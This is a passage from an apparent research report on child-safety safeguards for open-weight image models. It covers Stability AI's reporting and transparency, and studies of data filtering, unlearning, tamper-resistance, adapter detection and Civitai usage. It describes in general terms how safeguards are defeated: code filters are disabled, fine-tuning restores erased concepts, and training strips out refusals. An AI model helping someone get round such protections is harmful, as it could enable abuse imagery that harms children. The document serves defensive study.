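The promise may have been unrealistic. Portnoff and Simpson note that people can strip this kind of record from a file, and anyone running the model on their own computer could alter the software so that it never adds one. Stability AI tried other kinds of watermark but found they made the images worse. Still, some users would keep the default setting, and a mark would help to trace their images.

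### Why these measures stop at the server

Prompt filters, upload checks, account bans and NCMEC reports depend on hosted access, because the company can act only on requests, files and accounts on its servers. A useful NCMEC report must also include some information about who sent the image or prompt.

A customer that uses Stability AI's models through its hosted programming interface, such as a design app, can attach an identifier to each of its own users. If one of them tries to make abusive images, Stability AI can alert the customer, which can then find the person responsible. If the customer runs the model weights on its own machines instead, only the customer can monitor those users.

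Stability AI's acceptable use policy, its list of forbidden uses, covers both situations. It requires users of any of the company's technology to be at least 18 and forbids them to exploit or harm children. The policy is as hard to enforce on private copies as the licence is.

### Trying to scale up from 13

To estimate from the 13 reports how often people misuse downloaded copies to make CSAM, someone would first have to work out how many incidents occurred on the hosted service. That number is 13 divided by *r*, the average number of reports per detected incident, and by *d*, the share of incidents that the company detects. Dividing the result by *H*, the number of requests to the hosted service, gives the rate of incidents per request.

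To apply this rate to downloaded copies, they would multiply it by *L*, the number of requests that people run on those copies. They would also need *k*, which is how many times more common abuse is on downloaded copies than on the hosted service:

Estimate = 13 ÷ (*r* × *d* × *H*) × *L* × *k*

| Quantity | Who could know it? | Has Stability AI published it? |
|---|---|---|
| *r*: reports per detected incident | Stability AI, from its own records | No |
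| *d*: share of incidents detected | Nobody exactly; Stability AI could estimate it from the unflagged content its moderators check | No |
| *H*: hosted requests | Stability AI, and any cloud company that also hosts its models | No |
| *L*: requests on downloaded copies | Nobody | It can't |
| *k*: how much more common abuse is on those copies | Nobody | It can't |

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the last two rows. If the 13 reports concerned 10 incidents, and the company detected half of all incidents, there were 20 incidents in total. If it handled 100 million requests, that is one incident per 5 million requests. At the same rate, a billion requests on downloaded copies would lead to 200 incidents. If abuse were a hundred times more common there, the total would be 20,000.

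The real value of *k* is probably well above one. Someone who wants to make illegal images has a strong reason to avoid a service that checks prompts and reports users to the authorities, especially when a free alternative runs offline. This also makes the 13 reports hard to interpret on their own. The number could be low because few people want to misuse the models, or because people who want to misuse them run downloaded copies instead.

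Even this formula is generous, since it treats an attempt to upload a known image as equivalent to generating a new one. Download figures don't supply *L*, because one person may download a model and never use it while another makes thousands of images from a single copy. Examining a seized computer can tell police about a suspect but not about users in general.

Comparing companies' report counts doesn't help much either, because a company with more reports might have more abusive users, more users altogether or better detection. Runway sent NCMEC 516 reports in 2025, according to Runway's *Our Approach to Child Safety*. Anthropic sent 15,079 in the first half of 2026. Both numbers are small beside the 21.3 million reports of all kinds that NCMEC received in 2025, according to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026).

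Anthropic breaks its total down into 12,614 reports from matches with known images and 2,018 from a classifier that looks for new ones. Stability AI already has the information to publish a similar breakdown of its 13 reports, along with the number of hosted requests.

A second year of figures would also have helped, since readers could have compared them with the first. In November 2026 Stability AI still referred on its safety page to "our annual Transparency Report", but it does not appear to have published one covering April 2025 to April 2026. It has continued some child safety work, and in February 2026 it announced that it had become a full member of the Tech Coalition, an industry alliance against online child sexual abuse.

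### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Stability AI chose which figures to put in its own report. By contrast, researchers at Stanford and other universities use the same questions to score every company in their Foundation Model Transparency Index, which has had three editions since 2023. The index covers companies that make foundation models, which are large models that other people can adapt to many purposes.

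The Index has 100 indicators, and a company earns one point for each if it discloses enough and none if it doesn't. In the 2025 edition, 34 indicators cover what goes into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model itself, including its risks and how the company tested it, and 36 cover how the company distributes the model and how people use it.

In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), two researchers scored each indicator separately and then discussed any disagreement. Their initial scores matched in 89.4% of cases. Companies could then contest their scores or disclose more, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

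| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Source of the information | Stability AI's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | Researchers searched public documents | In the top group of four |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | Companies submitted reports | Close to the average |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40.69 | Seven companies submitted reports; researchers compiled the other six | Not scored |

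The best scores in the 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index ranged from 47 to 54, according to The Decoder's *Foundation Model Transparency Index shows lack of transparency among AI companies*. Every company in both editions scored higher in 2024, including Stability AI. In *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) assessed Stability AI on Stable Video Diffusion and noted that the company had significantly improved the model card during the assessment. Stability AI was the only company using outside data workers that disclosed what it paid them.

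In 2025 the researchers contacted Stability AI again and got no reply. Only 30% of the companies they contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The researchers compiled reports themselves for six companies they considered especially important, but Stability AI wasn't among them.

Part of the fall in the average from 58 to about 40 came from changes to the index rather than to what companies disclosed. Wan and colleagues replaced 55 of the 100 indicators, made some others stricter and left only nine unchanged. They also scored a different set of companies. But some of the decline was real. Seven of the nine companies in both editions scored lower, and a few stopped publishing things they had disclosed. AI21 Labs, for example, no longer gave the size of its training data.

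The published scores average 50 for the five companies whose main model had open weights and 35 for the other eight. Much of the difference comes from IBM, which scored 95, the highest in the Index's history. AI21 Labs scored 66, but Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, whose open models were much more prominent, scored only 31, 32 and 26. Publishing the weights lets people examine a model, but it doesn't oblige a company to explain how it trained or tested the model.

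### Withheld and unavailable information

The Index shows that companies disclose more about their rules for using models than about how people use them. In 2025 every company published a list of permitted and forbidden uses. On average, companies earned 69% of the points for acceptable use policies, but only 25% for usage data and 29% for the model's impact. Wan and colleagues found that no company gave detailed statistics on how much people used its main model.

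The 2024 edition shows the same gap. Bommasani and colleagues found that none of the 14 companies, including Stability AI, earned a point for disclosing which market sectors or individuals its model affected, where its users were, or how they used it.

A company may leave such a question unanswered because it is withholding the answer or because it doesn't have it. Anthropic, for example, described the information behind 27 of the 2025 indicators as proprietary, and Google declined to publish the computing power it had used, partly to protect trade secrets. In other cases, as developers told Bommasani and colleagues, only the businesses that run a model or their customers collect the information.

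A company that hosts its model can monitor requests directly, while open-weight developers often lack information about use. Yet in 2024 the median closed developer scored no higher than the median open one on the downstream indicators, which cover what happens after release. Closed developers did say more about how they enforced their rules.

In 2025 the researchers changed the scoring so that a company can earn a point by stating that it doesn't have a piece of information and naming the party that does. IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to other businesses, disclosed that they lacked information from their customers about how heavily people used their models and for what. They also had some of the highest scores for usage data, so a high score can partly reflect a company's openness about what it doesn't know.

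A developer that can identify a particular customer can refer people to that customer for usage figures. Stability AI, for example, could name the cloud companies and hosting platforms that distribute its models, and someone could then ask them for their figures. It couldn't do the same for someone who downloaded Stable Diffusion in 2022 and has run it offline ever since, because no other organisation is keeping a record of that person's prompts.

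Some of the gaps in Stability AI's report have nothing to do with this limit. The company could say what share of its training data it checked, how many prompts its testers used and how many accounts it closed. It could also test its models after fine-tuning, if it hasn't already, and publish the results.

Laws and voluntary agreements can push companies to disclose what they are withholding, but Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that both increasingly rely on private rather than public disclosure. A regulator could probably obtain the number of prompts that Stability AI blocked last year, but even a strict law could not get it the number of abusive prompts that people typed into private copies of the company's models.

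Stability AI can still learn something about those copies from what people post publicly. In 2024 it committed to using open-source intelligence, meaning publicly available information, to understand how people might be abusing its models. Its transparency report contains no findings from this work, not even on derivative models posted on hosting platforms.

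## Laboratory tests of safeguards on downloadable models

Stability AI has not described any test of what its models can do after someone else fine-tunes them, but academic researchers and at least one other developer have run such tests. The testers alter a model much as a third party might, then record how much work it takes to restore capabilities the developer tried to exclude.

Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, offer a simple measure of that work. Suppose a person spends time *t₁* modifying the model and time *t₂* making and checking each image, and needs *Q* images before one of them is very likely to show what they want. The total time is:

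*t₁* + *t₂* × *Q*

Users of a hosted model can usually do little except type prompts, so the developer should aim for a very large *Q*. With an open-weight release, the developer needs *t₁* to be about as long as it takes to train a new model from scratch. Otherwise someone can modify the model once and then make images as easily as if the safeguard had never existed.

### Filters outside the weights

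The safety classifier that came with Stable Diffusion was separate from the model's weights, and the surrounding code withheld any picture the classifier flagged. Users who run the model on their own computers can change that code. Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff (2025) note in *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* that minor changes are enough to disable such a filter. The image model works the same without it, so *t₁* is close to zero.

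A filter of this kind is still useful to people who leave it on, such as a teacher who doesn't want nudes appearing in class or an app maker who wants to screen customers' pictures. But it does almost nothing to stop someone who wants the pictures it blocks. A safeguard against that person has to be in the weights, so the developer must either keep the model from learning the unwanted content or train the finished model to suppress it.

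### Filtering unsafe images from the training data

Developers filter training data on the assumption that a model is worse at drawing what it was not trained on. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) tested this in *No Safe Dose* by training the same image model repeatedly on datasets that differed only in size and share of unsafe images. Friedrich works partly at Black Forest Labs, which makes the Flux image models.

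The researchers started with 7.94 million captioned images, nearly all made by other AI models. A classifier flagged 96,000 of them, or 1.2%, as unsafe, in categories that included nudity, sexual content, violence, hate, weapons and self-harm. For one version of the model, the researchers removed every flagged image. For two others, they repeated flagged images until these made up 5% or 9.6% of the collection. Each finished model then produced 10,000 images, 9,000 from prompts meant to draw out unsafe content and 1,000 from harmless prompts.

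| Unsafe share of training images | Unsafe output, all prompts | Unsafe output, adversarial prompts | Unsafe output, harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% | 18.3% | 1.2% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% | 22.8% | 0.9% |
| 5% | 25.5% | 28.2% | 1.0% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% | 29.2% | 0.5% |

More unsafe training images led to more unsafe output, although the effect levelled off above 5%. Three other classifiers gave quite different absolute rates but showed the same pattern. People who typed harmless prompts would not have noticed any difference between the models.

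The share of unsafe images mattered more than their number. When Friedrich and colleagues put the same 96,000 flagged images into a collection of 1 million instead of 8 million, unsafe output rose from 20.6% to 26.2%. Filtering did not measurably reduce image quality, so a developer has little reason to skip it.

Removing flagged images from the training data was far from a complete solution, because the model trained without them still produced unsafe pictures 16.6% of the time. Friedrich and colleagues describe the increase from 1.2% unsafe training images to 20.6% unsafe output as a 17-fold amplification. This is misleading because most of that output would have appeared without the flagged images, which account for about four percentage points.

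One possible explanation is that the filter had missed some unsafe images. To check, the researchers kept only images that all four classifiers labelled safe, but the rate fell only to 13.6%. When they trained on filtered photographs from the web instead of synthetic images, it rose to 23.1%. The rate fell the most, to 9.6%, when they replaced the text encoder, which turns a prompt into numbers, with one that other researchers had trained to avoid unsafe meanings.

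Friedrich and colleagues think the rest comes mainly from the model combining harmless things into something unsafe. This is plausible for their broad definition of "unsafe", since a model trained on pictures of knives and pictures of people can generate a stabbing without having been trained on a picture of one.

They also trained a model three times as large, with 3.6 billion parameters, which is about the size of SDXL's base model. Its rates were almost the same: 16.3% when trained without flagged images and 19.7% when trained with the original 1.2% of flagged images. This suggests that the result isn't limited to small models, but commercial developers train on far more images, and the experiment used only one type of model.

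Filtering had the strongest effect on nudity and sexual content. Nudity made up 27.9% of the flagged images but accounted for 1.8 of the four points, while weapons made up 37.5% and accounted for only 0.8. Hate and self-harm showed no clear relationship with the share of unsafe training images. Filtering therefore looks more promising against sexual imagery than it does from the overall rates. But Friedrich and colleagues did not test for CSAM or NCII, and they warn against treating their rates as evidence about illegal content.

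The last experiment is the most relevant to open weights. The researchers fine-tuned each model on a collection of attractive pictures that all four classifiers had judged entirely safe, and every model became less safe. The fully filtered model's rate of unsafe output rose from 16.6% to 25.3%, higher than the unfiltered model's rate before fine-tuning, though it remained safer than the other models after they were fine-tuned. Friedrich and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning made the models more capable and realistic in general, including at unsafe pictures. A hobbyist who only wanted prettier landscapes could therefore make a model less safe without knowing it.

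### Filtering out children

A developer could remove either depictions of children or adult sexual content from the training data to stop a model from combining the two. Creţu and colleagues tested removing the depictions of children.

The first problem is finding the images of children. The researchers compared more than 20 automatic methods that used images, captions or both. The best method found 93.9% of the images containing children in its test collection, but it also wrongly flagged 35% of the images without children. In a collection of billions, a 6% miss rate would leave millions of pictures of children in the training data. Checking 2 billion images one at a time would take between 10 and 476 years, depending on the method, though a company could shorten this by paying for many processors at once.

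Creţu and colleagues then trained models from scratch on two collections, with and without filtering. They could not lawfully test whether the models produced CSAM, so they tested for images of a child wearing glasses instead. Glasses, like nudity, change how a person looks, and in both cases the model has to combine two things it may have learned separately. Human raters judged whether each image showed a child wearing glasses.

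If each image succeeds with probability *r*, the chance of at least one success in *n* images is 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ. At a success rate of 23%, 12 images give a 95% chance. That was the worst result anyone got from a filtered model using prompts alone, and automatically improving the prompts reduced the number of images needed to 9 for one model and 7 for the other. The filter's one substantial effect was to make the children in the pictures look older. Raters judged them to be about 15 on average, compared with about seven and a half for the unfiltered models.

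Even this difference mostly disappeared after the researchers fine-tuned the filtered models on ordinary pictures of children, which took less than an hour. One model then needed one more image than its unfiltered counterpart, and the other needed no more. The children still looked about three years older than those from the unfiltered models. When the researchers taught the models to depict a particular child, they found no significant difference between filtered and unfiltered models.

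A better detector would not necessarily solve this. To imitate a perfect filter, Creţu and colleagues chose a Pokémon character that Stable Diffusion 1.4 could not have seen, because it first appeared three months after the model's release. No prompt they tried produced the character. After they fine-tuned the model on 200 pictures of it, 87 of 100 attempts produced an image of it wearing glasses.

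The researchers conclude that filtering pictures of children out of training data offers "no protection to open-weight models". This goes slightly beyond their evidence, since the fine-tuned models still drew somewhat older children. The researchers also used much smaller training collections than commercial developers do, and their stand-in always involved a visible face and ordinary clothes. But filtering would miss more pictures of children in a larger collection, so the experiments probably don't underestimate how well the filter would work in practice.

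Filtering out images of children also made the models worse for ordinary users. It removed about 27% of the training images in each collection. The filtered models drew older women when asked for a mother, and one of them had more trouble drawing playgrounds, presumably because most of the playground images in its training collection had children in them.

### Why filtering worked better for text

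The best result for data filtering comes from language models. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters to see whether filtering the training data could keep the models ignorant of biology that might help someone make a weapon. They tested the models with a public set of multiple-choice questions about related but fairly harmless knowledge, rather than actual weapons instructions. They first removed questions that other models could answer correctly from the answer choices alone.

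The stricter filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the main training data. A gentler version ran some of these documents through a classifier and kept the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, and the models performed as well as before on unrelated subjects.

The team then tried to teach the models the missing biology by fine-tuning them on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant text. The fine-tuning ran for 10,000 steps, each an adjustment of the weights after a small batch of examples. The filtered models remained substantially resistant throughout, whereas safeguards that developers add after training had typically failed within a few hundred steps. One of these safeguards also failed quickly when the researchers fine-tuned the model on ordinary encyclopaedia articles.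 The same kind of fine-tuning did not raise the filtered models' scores on the biology questions.

O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps is not very many, because anyone able to run 100 can probably run thousands more. A stronger attack might also have worked, so their results are only a lower bound on what an attacker could extract. When they gave a filtered model a passage containing the answer, it could use the passage well. An additional safeguard made this harder, but no combination they tried withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied passages.

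The researchers think the main obstacle for an attacker might be finding good material to train on. The biology documents and questions they used had cost their makers more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. Filtering seems to work best on precise knowledge that appears in a small part of the training data. In other researchers' experiments, filtering did not reliably stop language models from producing toxic text, which depends less on specific facts.

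This probably explains much of the contrast with image models. Restoring a visual concept may take only a modest number of pictures, and ordinary pictures of people are widely available. The image model has also already learned most of what it needs about bodies, light and skin. Discussing image models and CSAM, Ó Ciardha and colleagues cite *Deep Ignorance* as evidence that carefully chosen training data can make models more resistant to tampering. Experiments by Creţu and colleagues suggest that this result doesn't carry over easily to image models.

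### Unlearning and resistance to retraining

A developer that has already trained a model can try unlearning instead of retraining it on cleaner data. A well-known method, Erased Stable Diffusion, fine-tunes the model so that a prompt naming an unwanted concept steers the image away from it. If the concept is Van Gogh's style, for example, a user who asks for a painting in that style gets something else.

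The model may still contain much of what it knew about Van Gogh, however. Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues (2025), in *GIFT*, explain this with a result from information theory. An image model processes a picture through many layers, and the final output can't contain more information about the input than the layers before it:

information in the inner layers ≥ information in the output

Unlearning can therefore remove a concept from the output while leaving it in the inner layers. Further training then only has to reconnect the concept to the output, rather than teach it from scratch. When Abdalla and colleagues fine-tuned a model that had unlearned Van Gogh's style, the style returned by step 100. For an attacker, this was about as easy as fine-tuning the original Stable Diffusion.

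GIFT, their own method, tries to make the concept hard to relearn. It alternates between two kinds of training. The first uses ordinary pictures and keeps the model good at drawing them. The second uses pictures of the unwanted concept and minimises this quantity:

*L* = *L*(max) + *β* × *L*(noise)

The first term rewards the model for doing badly on the unwanted pictures. The second, weighted by *β*, pushes the activity of the model's inner layers towards random noise when it processes those pictures. GIFT adjusts the inner layers directly, unlike methods that work only on the output.

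Abdalla and colleagues tested GIFT on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 26 objects, ten artists' styles and explicit images. In the Van Gogh test, GIFT prevented the style from returning until about step 600. After that, the model could produce images close to those in the attacker's training set but could not apply the style to a new subject, such as a cat.

An older method, IMMA, resisted the same attack better, and a model protected with it produced only noise. But IMMA damaged the model's pictures of unrelated things and made it harder to fine-tune for harmless purposes. GIFT left unrelated pictures at about the quality of the original model. A developer that promotes its models as easy to customise would have trouble selling one protected with IMMA.

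Resisting 600 fine-tuning steps instead of 100 is a real improvement in the laboratory, but it makes little practical difference because 600 steps would probably take only minutes. Creţu and colleagues ran several thousand in less than an hour. The step counts aren't directly comparable with those in *Deep Ignorance*, which used different models and batches of examples, but neither method comes close to forcing an attacker to train a new model.

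Methods like GIFT also require the developer to choose what to protect against, such as nudity or imitation of a famous artist. The developer can't include the face of every private person whom somebody might want to humiliate, because it doesn't know who they are. It also can't easily stop the model from learning new faces in general, because people use the same ability to put themselves or consenting actors into pictures.

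### Testing a model as an attacker would alter it

Most of these experiments come from people who had no product to release, but in August 2025 OpenAI ran a similar test on its own open-weight language models before publishing them. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) argues that a rigorous assessment of an open-weight release should cover a reasonable range of ways someone could modify the model to do harm.

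*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, by playing the part of an attacker and retraining it with the company's own best training methods. The imagined attacker had technical expertise, good data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, and could retrain the model extensively but couldn't build one like it from scratch.

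OpenAI had trained the model to refuse dangerous requests. Its researchers first gave the model further training that rewarded compliance, which brought its refusal rate on unsafe prompts close to 0%. The model kept its general abilities. The drop in refusals was unsurprising because other researchers had already removed refusals from many open models, but few developers had reported doing this to their own model before release.

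In the second part, Wallace and colleagues tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they trained it to answer specialist questions while searching the web. It improved substantially on several tests, and on one it went from refusing nearly everything to beating human experts. It remained worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

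Wallace and colleagues compared the altered model with o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" risk level. In biology, High means that a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The altered gpt-oss was slightly better than o3 on one of the company's biology tests, but worse on the others and in cybersecurity. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model did not reach High in either field.

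Wallace and colleagues also estimated the release's marginal risk, meaning the harm it adds beyond what existing tools allow. On most biology tests, some other open-weight model scored about as well as the unaltered gpt-oss. The altered version was generally the best of the open models, but often by a small margin. The researchers hadn't fine-tuned the other models similarly, so the comparison probably exaggerates its lead. They concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability, and their findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

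OpenAI had an interest in this outcome, and it chose both the tests and the threshold. It did involve an outside group, SecureBio, which found the altered model similar to o3 on average. The results are still far more informative than a statement that a model refuses harmful prompts, because the company measured what the model could do after someone removed its refusals. An estimate of marginal risk also goes out of date, since each new release changes the set of existing tools used for comparison.

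The study also included a small test of data filtering. OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of some biology material in gpt-oss's training data, but the model still did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* had a much clearer effect, possibly because it removed whole categories of documents instead of thinning them out.

The developer of an image model could run a similar test much more cheaply, because the realistic attacker is often a hobbyist with a home graphics card rather than a laboratory with millions of dollars. The developer could use lawful explicit images of adults who had consented to this use. Kamachee and colleagues found no mention of such a test for any of the ten video models they examined.

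### Auditing without making illegal images

Testing for CSAM is harder because the United States and several other countries ban generating such images, even for safety tests. Developers and researchers who use a stand-in, such as adult nudity or a child wearing glasses, have to assume that the model would behave similarly with CSAM.

Researchers from MIT, Boston University and the child protection group Thorn developed a method that avoids part of this problem by examining an adapter without producing any pictures (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluation without Generation*). They call it Gaussian probing, after the bell-shaped distribution from which they draw random noise.

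The auditor loads the adapter with its original model, feeds in random noise without a prompt, and lets the model begin its usual work of removing noise. The software records the activity in some of the model's inner layers at each step. It never runs the decoder that would turn the result into a picture. If *H*(*ν*) is the average activity for one sample of noise *ν*, the adapter's signature is the average over *m* samples:

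signature = [*H*(*ν*₁) + *H*(*ν*₂) + … + *H*(*νₘ*)] ÷ *m*

Adapters trained on similar content should change the model's activity in similar ways. A simple classifier trained on adapters with known content can learn which changes are associated with CSAM.

Suriyakumar and colleagues first tested the method on adapters they had trained themselves, 1,000 for ordinary content and 1,000 for adult content. They then tested it on about 1,000 adapters from Civitai and a small number specialised for CSAM, which they accessed through authorised organisations. The researchers never held the illegal material. The method identified every CSAM adapter for all three original models in the study. It also flagged some adapters labelled as ordinary or adult content, from less than 1% to about 4% depending on the model. Some of the flagged adult adapters may have had CSAM in their training data.

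The perfect detection rate is based on only 18 adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 34 for SDXL and 74 for a Flux model. If the 18 were a random sample, a method that misses 15% of such adapters would still have about a 5% chance of finding all of them. Suriyakumar and colleagues say they aren't claiming near-perfect detection in practice.

False alarms would matter more on a large platform. Suppose a site checks 100,000 adapters, 100 of which are specialised for CSAM, and the method flags all 100 along with 1% of the rest. Staff would have about 1,100 adapters to review instead of 100,000, but only one in eleven would be specialised for CSAM. They could look at each adapter's description and its uploader's history, but they couldn't lawfully settle a doubtful case by generating an image.

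The researchers also considered an uploader who tries to disguise an adapter. Classifiers that work directly from the numbers in the file can learn irrelevant clues, such as the size of the changes to the weights. On Civitai, adapters for adult content tended to make larger changes than others. When Suriyakumar and colleagues evened out this difference, the direct method became noticeably worse at telling adult adapters from ordinary ones, while Gaussian probing worked as well as before. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026) presents a later method that also works from the numbers in the file, but uses only the main directions of change. It doesn't run the model, so a platform with many uploads would need less computing power to use it.

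According to the paper on Gaussian probing, the method detects adapters that somebody trained directly on child sexual abuse material (CSAM). It doesn't cover abilities that arise when people combine several models, or measure what an original model could do by itself. The press release, WebWire's *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*, describes the method more broadly, as a way to determine "whether a model can produce CSAM". A hosting platform could use it to screen uploads, but a developer couldn't use it to find out how easily strangers could adapt an unreleased model to produce CSAM.

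### How many people will try, and with what

Laboratory tests can estimate how much effort a modification takes, but not how many people will make that effort. Kamachee and colleagues argue that obstacles reduce harm even when they don't stop everyone. This is reasonable for an impulsive user, such as a teenager who wants a fake nude of a classmate and would give up after an hour of error messages. Creţu and colleagues instead consider people who seek CSAM. These people already break the law and use sophisticated tools to get it, and they may share costs and be willing to wait days for a result.

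The two groups are also connected, because someone with the skill and patience to defeat a safeguard can upload the altered model for the teenager to download. For everyone who downloads it, *t₁* is the download time. A finding that a safeguard is too difficult for most people to defeat would therefore be much less reassuring than it sounds, unless hosting platforms removed the altered copies.

Researchers also can't test safeguards against techniques that don't exist yet, such as DreamBooth when Stable Diffusion came out. Newer techniques can also weaken a safeguard unintentionally. Many developers now release faster versions of their image models, which need one to four steps to make a picture instead of several dozen. Ziv and Sharif (2026), in *Haste Makes Waste?*, found that these versions were often less safe than the slower originals, and that existing unlearning methods worked markedly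 worse on them.

The results were similar whether the researchers applied unlearning before or after speeding up the model. They developed a method specifically for fast models, which reduced unsafe output from one Flux model to 4.6%, compared with at least 16.1% for the earlier methods they tried. A developer that had published its weights with an older safeguard couldn't add the new one to copies people had already downloaded, and anyone could turn those copies into a faster, less safe version.

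## What changed when releases and platform rules changed

Laboratory tests can measure how hard a safeguard is to defeat, but not whether people will try to defeat it, return to an older model or move to another site. The best evidence on those questions comes from what users did after a company changed its model or its rules. Nobody assigned users to these changes at random, and other things usually changed at the same time, so before-and-after comparisons are weaker evidence than an experiment. But they involve real users, many of whom had strong reasons to get around the change.

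### Three versions of Stable Diffusion

The developers of Stable Diffusion 1 trained it on web images that included pornography and, as researchers discovered in December 2023, some CSAM. For version 2, released in November 2022, Stability AI removed adult content from the training data with a filter made by LAION, the data's supplier. It did this to limit the model's ability to produce CSAM, according to Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026), which cites reporting from the time.

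Many users disliked the result, and one called it "censorship". Kamachee and colleagues quote forum posts from the following months. One user wrote that people had abandoned version 2 because it couldn't generate NSFW content, and another complained that it was also poor at celebrities and artists' styles.

SDXL followed in July 2023. Its technical report gives no details about NSFW material in the training data. Kamachee and colleagues write that Stability AI "appears to have reverted" to training on such material, but they infer this from the backlash against version 2 and from how people later used SDXL. Stability AI says on its safety page that it filters the training data of versions it developed on its own, which seems to include SDXL. Both accounts could be partly right, since a lenient filter could let some NSFW material through.

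To see how people used each version, Kamachee and colleagues counted the derivative models on Civitai tagged NSFW. They also give the ratio of NSFW to "safe for work" (SFW) derivatives. Dividing the NSFW count by this ratio gives an estimate of the SFW count, from which the totals and shares can be calculated.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW derivatives | 37,075 | 186 | 19,015 |
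| Ratio of NSFW to SFW | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| SFW derivatives (calculated) | about 75,700 | about 930 | about 27,600 |
| All derivatives (calculated) | about 112,700 | about 1,120 | about 46,600 |
| NSFW share (calculated) | 33% | 17% | 41% |

Version 2 had about 200 times fewer NSFW derivatives than version 1, and about 80 times fewer SFW derivatives. The filter for adult content was not meant to discourage SFW derivatives, so filtering alone may not explain the drop in NSFW ones.

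The fall in NSFW derivatives is the product of two changes:

200-fold fall in NSFW derivatives ≈ 100-fold fall in all derivatives × 2-fold fall in the NSFW share

Most of the difference therefore reflects how few people built anything on version 2. If its derivatives had been NSFW as often as version 1's, there would have been about 370 NSFW derivatives, compared with 37,075 for version 1. The actual number was 186 because a smaller share were NSFW.

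SDXL had about 100 times as many NSFW derivatives as version 2, because it had about 42 times as many derivatives in total and the NSFW share was about 2.4 times as high.

Kamachee and colleagues also searched Civitai for explicit images made with each version. Three search terms produced at least 179,345 results for version 1, at least 300,000 for SDXL and only 128 for version 2. Civitai displays no more than 100,000 results per search, so the SDXL figure probably means all three searches hit the limit. The counts can't show whether people used version 1 or SDXL more for explicit images. Without a matching count of ordinary images, they also can't separate the effect of the filter from version 2's general unpopularity.

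### Did the filter make version 2 unpopular?

If people avoided version 2 because of the filter, as some users said they did, the whole 200-fold fall might count as an effect of filtering. People who wanted sexual images may also have been among the most active makers of derivatives and tools, including harmless ones, so version 2 could have lost many SFW derivatives when it lost those users.

But for version 2, Stability AI had also replaced the text encoder with one that LAION had trained, and prompts that had worked well on version 1 often gave different results. The new encoder is a more plausible explanation than the adult-content filter for why the model was worse at imitating painters.

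The filter also removed more than intended. When Stability AI released version 2.1 in December 2022, it acknowledged that the original filter had greatly reduced the number of people in the training data, which made it harder to generate good pictures of them. The company made the filter less aggressive, though it still removed adult content. Someone who only wanted to make fantasy portraits could therefore have had a good reason to prefer version 1. The excessive removal was a fault in Stability AI's filtering, and a more accurate filter might have avoided it. In the laboratory, Friedrich and colleagues filtered out unsafe images without measurably reducing image quality, but their filter removed only 1.2% of the collection.

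Version 1 also came out three months before version 2, and in that time people built tools such as DreamBooth around it. An adapter made for one version doesn't generally work with another, so users who switched to version 2 had to give up the adapters they had collected. Each new adapter for version 1 made switching less attractive. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) lists the 30 most downloaded adapters on Civitai in January 2025, and none is labelled as made for version 2. Many of the 30 were general tools for improving detail or correcting badly drawn hands.

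The filter probably contributed to version 2's failure, but the figures can't show how much. Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge that changes in the model's design or in users' preferences may also have played a part. They fairly describe the link between filtering and reduced NSFW use as a "strong association".

Even the halved NSFW share doesn't isolate the filter's effect. People who wanted sexual images could keep using version 1, so those who chose version 2 were probably less interested in such images. The share may also depend on when people used each version. Wagner and Cetinic found that the NSFW share of images posted on Civitai rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024. If derivative models followed a similar trend, a version that people used mainly in early 2023 would have a lower NSFW share than one they used mainly in 2024, even if Stability AI had filtered both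 in the same way. This could account for some of the difference between version 2 and SDXL.

The comparison is also weak evidence of how much abuse the filter prevented overall, because someone who rejected version 2 and went back to version 1 would have made the same images as before. If Stability AI had released only the filtered model in August 2022, abusers would have had to train the missing content into it themselves or wait for another developer's model. By November it was too late to test this, because version 1 was already on people's computers.

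A more recent case suggests that filtering doesn't always make a model unpopular or keep people from using it for sexual content. Alibaba reported filtering the training data of its video model Wan. In late 2025, Kamachee and colleagues searched for ten video models on Civitai and on a site that archives Civitai's models. Wan accounted for 41% of the SFW results and 62% of the NSFW results. But Alibaba may have filtered only lightly.

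Version 2, the filtered model, lost users to Stability AI's own earlier release. A class action expanded in July 2026 to include Stability AI alleges that the company then loosened its safeguards to win users back. The company told reporters that safety is a top priority.

### Civitai bans models of real people

Although developers decide what goes into a model, hosting platforms decide which derivatives are easy to find. Civitai had long allowed adapters that depict real people while forbidding explicit images of them. This rule was weak because people could use the same adapter of an actress's face to generate a red-carpet photograph or a pornographic scene, and Civitai could not see what they made after downloading the file.

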